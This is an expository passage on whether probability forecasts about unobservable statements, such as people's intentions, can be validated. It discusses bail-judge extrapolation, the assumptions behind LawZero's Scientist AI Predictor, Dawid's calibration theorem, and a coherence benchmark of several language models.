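*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) estimates the missing part by extrapolation. If a judge released everyone, we would observe the average rate of misconduct (failing to appear or being arrested for a new crime) among all defendants. No such judge exists, but New York City assigns cases to judges almost at random, so the trend across judges with high release rates indicates that rate. As an invented example, suppose that judges who release 70%, 80% and 90% of defendants see misconduct rates of 20%, 22% and 24% among those they release. If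 the trend continues, the rate with everyone released would be 26%. The 10% whom the most lenient judges detain would then have a rate of (0.26 − 0.9 × 0.24)/0.1 = 44%, almost twice the rate among those they release.

This kind of comparison is an exception to the rule that outcomes cannot test the assumption. If judges get similar cases, and misconduct rates among released defendants with identical files are higher under more lenient judges, then judges are detaining riskier people for reasons the files omit. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) formalizes the idea by treating the decision-maker's identity as an instrument, a factor that affects whose outcome is observed but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome.

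In New York, Arnold and colleagues found that judges released white defendants at a rate 6.8 percentage points higher than Black defendants. Using the extrapolated risks, they attribute 4.2 points of this gap to judges treating people with the same potential for misconduct differently, and the remaining third or so to differences in risk that the raw comparison ignores. They add that these differences may result from discrimination elsewhere, such as heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods. Accounting for the hidden outcomes changed the conclusion substantially, although most of the raw gap remained. They report that the main finding holds under different extrapolations, but they estimate an average for each group, not a rate for each kind of file.

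Interest in these methods is growing because people want to compare AI systems with human decision-makers. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) points out that the data for such a comparison come from the decision system that the new one would improve on. Methods that use differences between judges need several people who face similar cases but differ in how readily they make decisions that reveal the answer. Courts and lenders often have such people. If nobody has ever resolved a kind of question, there is no lenient judge to extrapolate from, and the case for equal rates depends entirely on the argument about mechanisms and records.

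## What the Scientist AI proposal assumes about unobservable statements

LawZero, a research organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wants to build an AI safety system called Scientist AI around a Predictor, which takes a statement in ordinary language and returns the probability that it is true. *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a claim that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, for which the Predictor returns 0.05. The Predictor would also serve as a guardrail, estimating how much harm an answer could cause so that the system can withhold it if the risk is too high. That risk often depends on what the user intends to do with the answer, so the Predictor needs to assign probabilities to claims about people's intentions, which nobody else can observe directly.

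### How the Predictor handles statements that nobody observes

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) use Bayes' theorem to define the training target. The prior assigns a probability to every causal model in a very large class, where a causal model is a program that specifies how each fact about the world depends on other facts and on chance. Updating the prior on a fixed dataset of n observations gives the posterior P_n. For a query (x, y), the Predictor estimates how likely y is given x, and training should bring this estimate, Q(y | x), close to P_n(y | x).

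Direct measurements, program outputs and proven theorems enter the dataset as facts. Almost everything else enters as a communication act, a record that a particular source said a particular thing. If a factory owner writes that his factory will stay open, the dataset records only that he wrote it. Whether the claim is true becomes a latent variable, an unobserved statement that may help to explain the record. His intentions can be latent variables too. A second trained component, the Explainer, proposes latent statements and must always include the truth of the claim among them. The Predictor assigns these statements probabilities. Training adjusts the probabilities according to how well the statements help to explain the observations, because there are no known answers to score them against.

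### Observable and unobservable statements

Bengio and colleagues call a statement observable if it has some chance of entering the dataset directly, or if someone could in principle deduce it from statements that do. All other statements, such as those about the intentions, thoughts and beliefs of agents, are unobservable. They write that the best we can generally do for these is infer a probability. This distinction differs from the one between resolvable and unresolvable questions. A statement about how a coin landed is observable even if a flood destroyed the record of the toss, but the question of how it landed is unresolvable.

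Two requirements limit what the Predictor can learn. The class of causal models must contain a correct one, and the dataset, as it grows, must come to hold as much information about the causal model as all the observable statements together. The second requirement concerns only observable statements, so the dataset can meet it without ever distinguishing between two causal models that differ only about intentions.

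A third requirement is that every future variable must share its causal mechanism with some past variable, so the laws that governed past events also govern future ones. This resembles the earlier premise that answers arise in the same way whether or not anyone checks, but it applies to time. It justifies using past weather to forecast rain. It helps less with intentions, because if past data never determined the mechanism that produces intentions, predictions of future intentions have the same uncertainty.

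The framework is more careful than a missing-at-random assumption in one respect: it includes variables for which statement entered the dataset at each step, and the posterior conditions on them. The Predictor can therefore consider theories about how answers become known. In the drug-trial example, it could give some probability to both the theory that researchers favoured successes and the theory that they published regardless of the result. But both theories fit the published record equally well, so the data don't change the odds between them, and the forecast for the unpublished trials depends on the prior.

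### The assumption about deployment queries

The accuracy argument relies on the Predictor approaching the posterior on the queries it will actually receive. Let λ be the distribution of queries after training, and let Q_t be the Predictor after an amount t of training. Assumption 4.13 of the paper states that there are margins δ_t, shrinking to zero, such that

λ{(x, y) : |Q_t(y | x) − P_n(y | x)| > δ_t} → 0 as t grows.

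The Scientist AI proposal assumes that the share of deployment queries on which the Predictor differs from the posterior by more than a shrinking margin goes to zero. A transfer result would instead derive this from the Predictor's closeness to the posterior on the training queries.

Bengio and colleagues also require a training loss such that any sequence of Predictors whose loss approaches the minimum also approaches the posterior P_n at every query. If training drove the loss to its minimum, it would follow that the Predictor is close to the posterior under any fixed mix of queries, for the same reason that conditional calibration survives covariate shift. This requirement includes an overlap premise, because a loss averaged over training queries constrains only the answers to queries with some weight in training.

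The derivation would still not be enough, because the paper does not show that any feasible training process reaches the minimum. Short of the minimum, the weight ratio matters again, because the Predictor's average error relative to the posterior can be small in training but large in use if users often ask the queries it gets wrong. A tester cannot measure either error directly, since P_n is generally too hard to compute.

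Bengio and colleagues use the assumption to prove that the Predictor becomes epistemically cautious, meaning that it rarely makes a confident forecast that the posterior does not support. At a tolerance of 0.1, for example, the Predictor fails when its forecast is above 0.95 but P_n is below 0.9, or when its forecast is below 0.05 but P_n is above 0.1. Every such failure involves a gap of more than 0.05, and the assumption already makes gaps that large vanishingly rare among deployment queries.

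Their next proposition concerns observable statements whose truth someone could deduce from the observed data. It treats the Predictor as a classifier that answers "true" when its probability is close to 1, "false" when it is close to 0, and "unknown" otherwise. With enough data and computation, these answers approach those of the posterior in the limit of infinite data. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this guarantee excludes most statements because the data do not settle them. It also excludes statements about intentions, which are not observable.

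For unobservable statements, the Scientist AI proposal replaces the question of whether the statement is true with the question of what probability the posterior P_n gives it. Whether a person intends to close a factory may be unobservable, but whether P_n gives that statement a probability below 0.4 is a mathematical fact about the prior and the dataset. If the Predictor is within 0.02 of the posterior and answers 0.35, then the posterior probability is between 0.33 and 0.37. A guardrail can use this range to decide whether the posterior probability exceeds a threshold. But the guarantee covers only the posterior probability of the intention, not how often people with the same record have that intention.

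### Closeness to the posterior and closeness to the world

Let η be the true rate for a query. The Predictor's error satisfies

|Q − η| ≤ |Q − P_n| + |P_n − η|.

More computation can reduce the first term, but reducing the second requires more informative data or a better prior. The formal results on accuracy concern the first term, and the paper defines an accurate Predictor as one that approaches P_n, covers the intended meaning of the statements and is epistemically cautious. Bengio and colleagues say that P_n can be mistaken because of a bad prior, insufficient data or a misspecified model. They still call it honest because it has no strategic aim in what it reports.

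The safety argument has the same limit. Bengio and colleagues define a dangerous Predictor as one whose guarded use raises the log-odds of a specified harm, calculated under P_n, by more than a set threshold. As a result, they write, "the classical train-to-deployment generalization problem is turned into an optimization question". They leave open whether the dataset contains enough information for the posterior to identify the relevant hazards. They also exclude harms from honest mistakes due to a lack of data or computation, corrections for finite data and computation, and the possibility that somebody engineered the prior or the data.

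This is a reasonable scope for a paper about whether training could give a Predictor hidden goals. But accurately estimating how likely a person is to have a harmful intention requires the second term to be small, and the paper does not show that it is.

### Why Bayesians expect to be calibrated

A classical theorem seems to imply that Bayesian probabilities are automatically calibrated. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid (1982) considers a coherent forecaster, meaning one whose probabilities obey the laws of probability. Each day the forecaster gives a probability for an event, then learns the outcome before the next forecast. A tester picks days to check, using any rule that depends only on information available before the outcome. Dawid proves that if the tester picks infinitely many days, the forecaster must be certain that the share of those days on which the event happens will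 approach their average forecast for those days.

The proof treats the forecast errors like winnings in a fair game. Under the forecaster's own probabilities, each error has an expected value of zero given everything known beforehand, whichever days the tester picks. Dawid divides each error on a chosen day by the number of days chosen so far. The variances of these scaled errors add up to at most π²/24, or about 0.41, so their running total converges, and the average error on the chosen days therefore goes to zero. The tester has to pick each day without using its outcome, because a tester who picked only dry days would find no rain among them.

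A simpler calculation covers events that nobody ever observes. Let D be the data, let p = P(Y = 1 | D) be the forecaster's probability, and let c(D) be 1 if somebody asks the question after seeing the data and 0 otherwise. Once D is known, c(D) is fixed and Y − p has an average of zero, so

E[c(D) · (Y − p)] = 0.

Y can be an intention, and c can be any rule for choosing queries from the data. This is the multicalibration condition with a tolerance of zero and a collection that includes every function of the data. A Bayesian is therefore always conditionally calibrated by their own probabilities, on both observable and unobservable statements. But the average E is taken over the Bayesian's own prior.

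Statisticians use this fact to check software. They draw a hidden parameter from the prior, simulate data from it, compute the posterior and compare it with the parameter, as *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018) describes. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) explains that the parameter drawn from the prior also counts as a draw from the posterior. The parameter is known in the simulation, so the check works even for quantities that nobody could observe in reality. But a program that ignores the data and returns the prior, the Bayesian version of the base-rate forecaster, would also pass this kind of check, as *Benchmarking Simulation-Based Inference* (2021) notes.

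Dawid shows that the forecasts will be calibrated in the real world if the forecaster's model includes the true distribution, the prior rules out none of the model's possibilities, and the data eventually determine the model's parameters. Joseph Kadane, in a published comment on the paper, points out that a person who is sure it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent, whatever the weather turns out to be.

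Oakes (1985) shows that, for any such forecaster, there is a possible world in which the forecasts are miscalibrated. In his example, the chance of rain is the forecast plus 0.5 if the forecast is at most 0.5, and 1 minus the forecast otherwise. It then rains on 80% of the days with a forecast of 0.3. Anyone who kept a record of the weather would soon notice the miscalibration, but there is no such record for unobservable statements.

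### Two theories that predict the same observations

Suppose two theories explain why people return lost wallets. According to theory A, they all act out of concern for the owner. According to theory B, they all act to feel good about themselves. Suppose also that both theories give the same probability to everything anyone will ever record, including what people do and what they say about their motives.

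By Bayes' theorem, the odds of A against B after seeing the data are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities that the two theories assign to the data, which is always 1. Two forecasters who start with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for A will therefore still have those probabilities after any amount of data. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) describes the general problem, in which the observed data provide no information to update the prior for a particular parameter.

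The two forecasters agree on every resolvable question. If y is something observable, a forecaster with probability a for theory A states

a · P(y | A, D) + (1 − a) · P(y | B, D),

and the two conditional probabilities are equal, so a has no effect. The forecasters therefore have identical scores, identical reliability diagrams and identical results in every subgroup. But when someone asks whether a particular person returned a wallet out of concern, one says 0.9 and the other says 0.1. If A is true, their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.81, and if B is true, the errors are reversed.

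Both priors are compatible with the requirements above. The class of causal models contains the true theory, the data hold all the information about it that observable statements can provide, and the mechanisms stay the same over time. A Predictor could match either posterior exactly, and each forecaster would expect to be calibrated. Across 1,000 returned wallets, the share returned out of concern will be either 1 or 0, but the first forecaster's expected share is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Dawid's theorem rules out this kind of failure for a coherent forecaster who learns the outcomes, because after a few answers they would know which theory is true.

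Such exact ties are probably rare. Bengio and colleagues argue that most latent statements should be better constrained, because each has to fit many observations at once, including paraphrases, translations, measurements and reports from many sources. A wrong interpretation should therefore explain the data less efficiently. For example, a man who plans to close a factory usually stops ordering materials, so his orders are evidence about his plan. Bengio and colleagues say this premise needs empirical testing, and suggest checking whether a Predictor's answers stay consistent across paraphrases, translations and contradictory statements.

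Theories that make similar predictions can take a great deal of data to tell apart. Raising a theory's probability from 0.1 to 0.9 requires data that are 81 times more likely under that theory than under its rival. If the true theory predicts that a behaviour will occur 70% of the time and its rival predicts 50%, this takes about 53 independent observations on average. If the predictions are 52% and 50%, it takes about 5,500.

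When the data fit two theories equally well, their relative probability depends on the prior. Bengio and colleagues suggest a prior that favours causal models with short descriptions. If each additional bit halves a theory's prior probability, a theory three bits shorter than its only rival starts with odds of 8 to 1, or a probability of 0.89. But a theory's length depends on the language used to write it, and a different language could easily reverse a three-bit difference. A simplicity prior is a sensible default for science, but this dependence on language makes it weak evidence about a particular person's motives.

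### A consistency test that needs no answers

One property of the Predictor can be tested without answers. By the law of total probability, the probability of a statement X must equal its average over the possible states z of a latent variable:

P(X) = Σ P(z) · P(X | z).

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested whether seven current language models obey the law of total probability when they have to infer the latent variable from evidence. In one item, three sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close. The prompt gives their track records and states that 65% of sources are careful and the rest careless. In separate conversations, Potash asked for the probability that the plant will close, the probability that one of the sources is careful, and the probability of closure if that source is careful or careless. The correct answers are 0.307, 0.258, 0.114 and 0.374 respectively,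 which satisfy the law because 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Other items involved diagnosing a machine fault from an inspection log, estimating a treatment's effect from a table of counts, and judging claims with several parts. Potash had the names in these claims replaced with invented ones so that models could not answer from memory. Some items gave every probability as a number, and others used only words such as "usually".

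Each model answered the same 1,590 prompts. The residual is the difference in log-odds between a model's direct answer and the answer implied by its other probabilities. Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. Potash also asked some items in three wordings to separate persistent inconsistency from noise due to wording. The last column gives the direct answer's average error in log-odds, which Potash could calculate because the items have known true probabilities.

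| Model | Average residual | Persistent residual (95% interval) | Error against truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | 0.41 |
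| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 0.50 |

(The persistent residual is a root mean square over a subset of the items, so it can exceed the average residual.)

The models were nearly consistent on the simpler items that gave every number, with average residuals of at most 0.055. They did worst on the multi-part claims described only in words, with average residuals of 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. The persistent inconsistencies varied mostly from item to item, so no fixed correction would remove them. Longer reasoning didn't help either. GPT and Opus used about 400 to 500 reasoning tokens per answer and were the most consistent, while DeepSeek used about 16,900. The estimates of persistent inconsistency come from only 83 cases, so their intervals are wide.

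A nonzero residual means that at least one of the model's probabilities differs from the true rate, because the true conditional rates obey the law of total probability. Coherence is therefore necessary for conditional calibration. In Potash's data, direct answers had two to five times as much error when the residual was above 0.5 as when it was at most 0.1. Part of this difference is arithmetic, since the residual can't exceed the sum of the errors in the direct answer and the answer implied by the parts. The residual also doesn't show which of the two to trust. The implied answer was closer to the truth in only 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model.

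But a forecaster can be coherent without being calibrated. One that answers 0.5 to every question passes the coherence test, because 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. Both wallet forecasters also pass, since each one's probabilities come from a single consistent distribution. Even when the residual was at most 0.1, the models' average error was between 0.21 and 0.41, or about 5 to 10 percentage points near 50%. Some of that error comes from how the models turned words like "usually" into numbers.

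Potash tested general-purpose models without Scientist AI training, so the results do not show how coherent a trained Predictor would be. The items are also easier than real questions about intentions because they state how common careful sources are, in numbers or in words, so the model does not have to supply its own prior. For a real person's motives, the Predictor would have to supply the prior, and either 0.9 or 0.1 would pass a coherence test.
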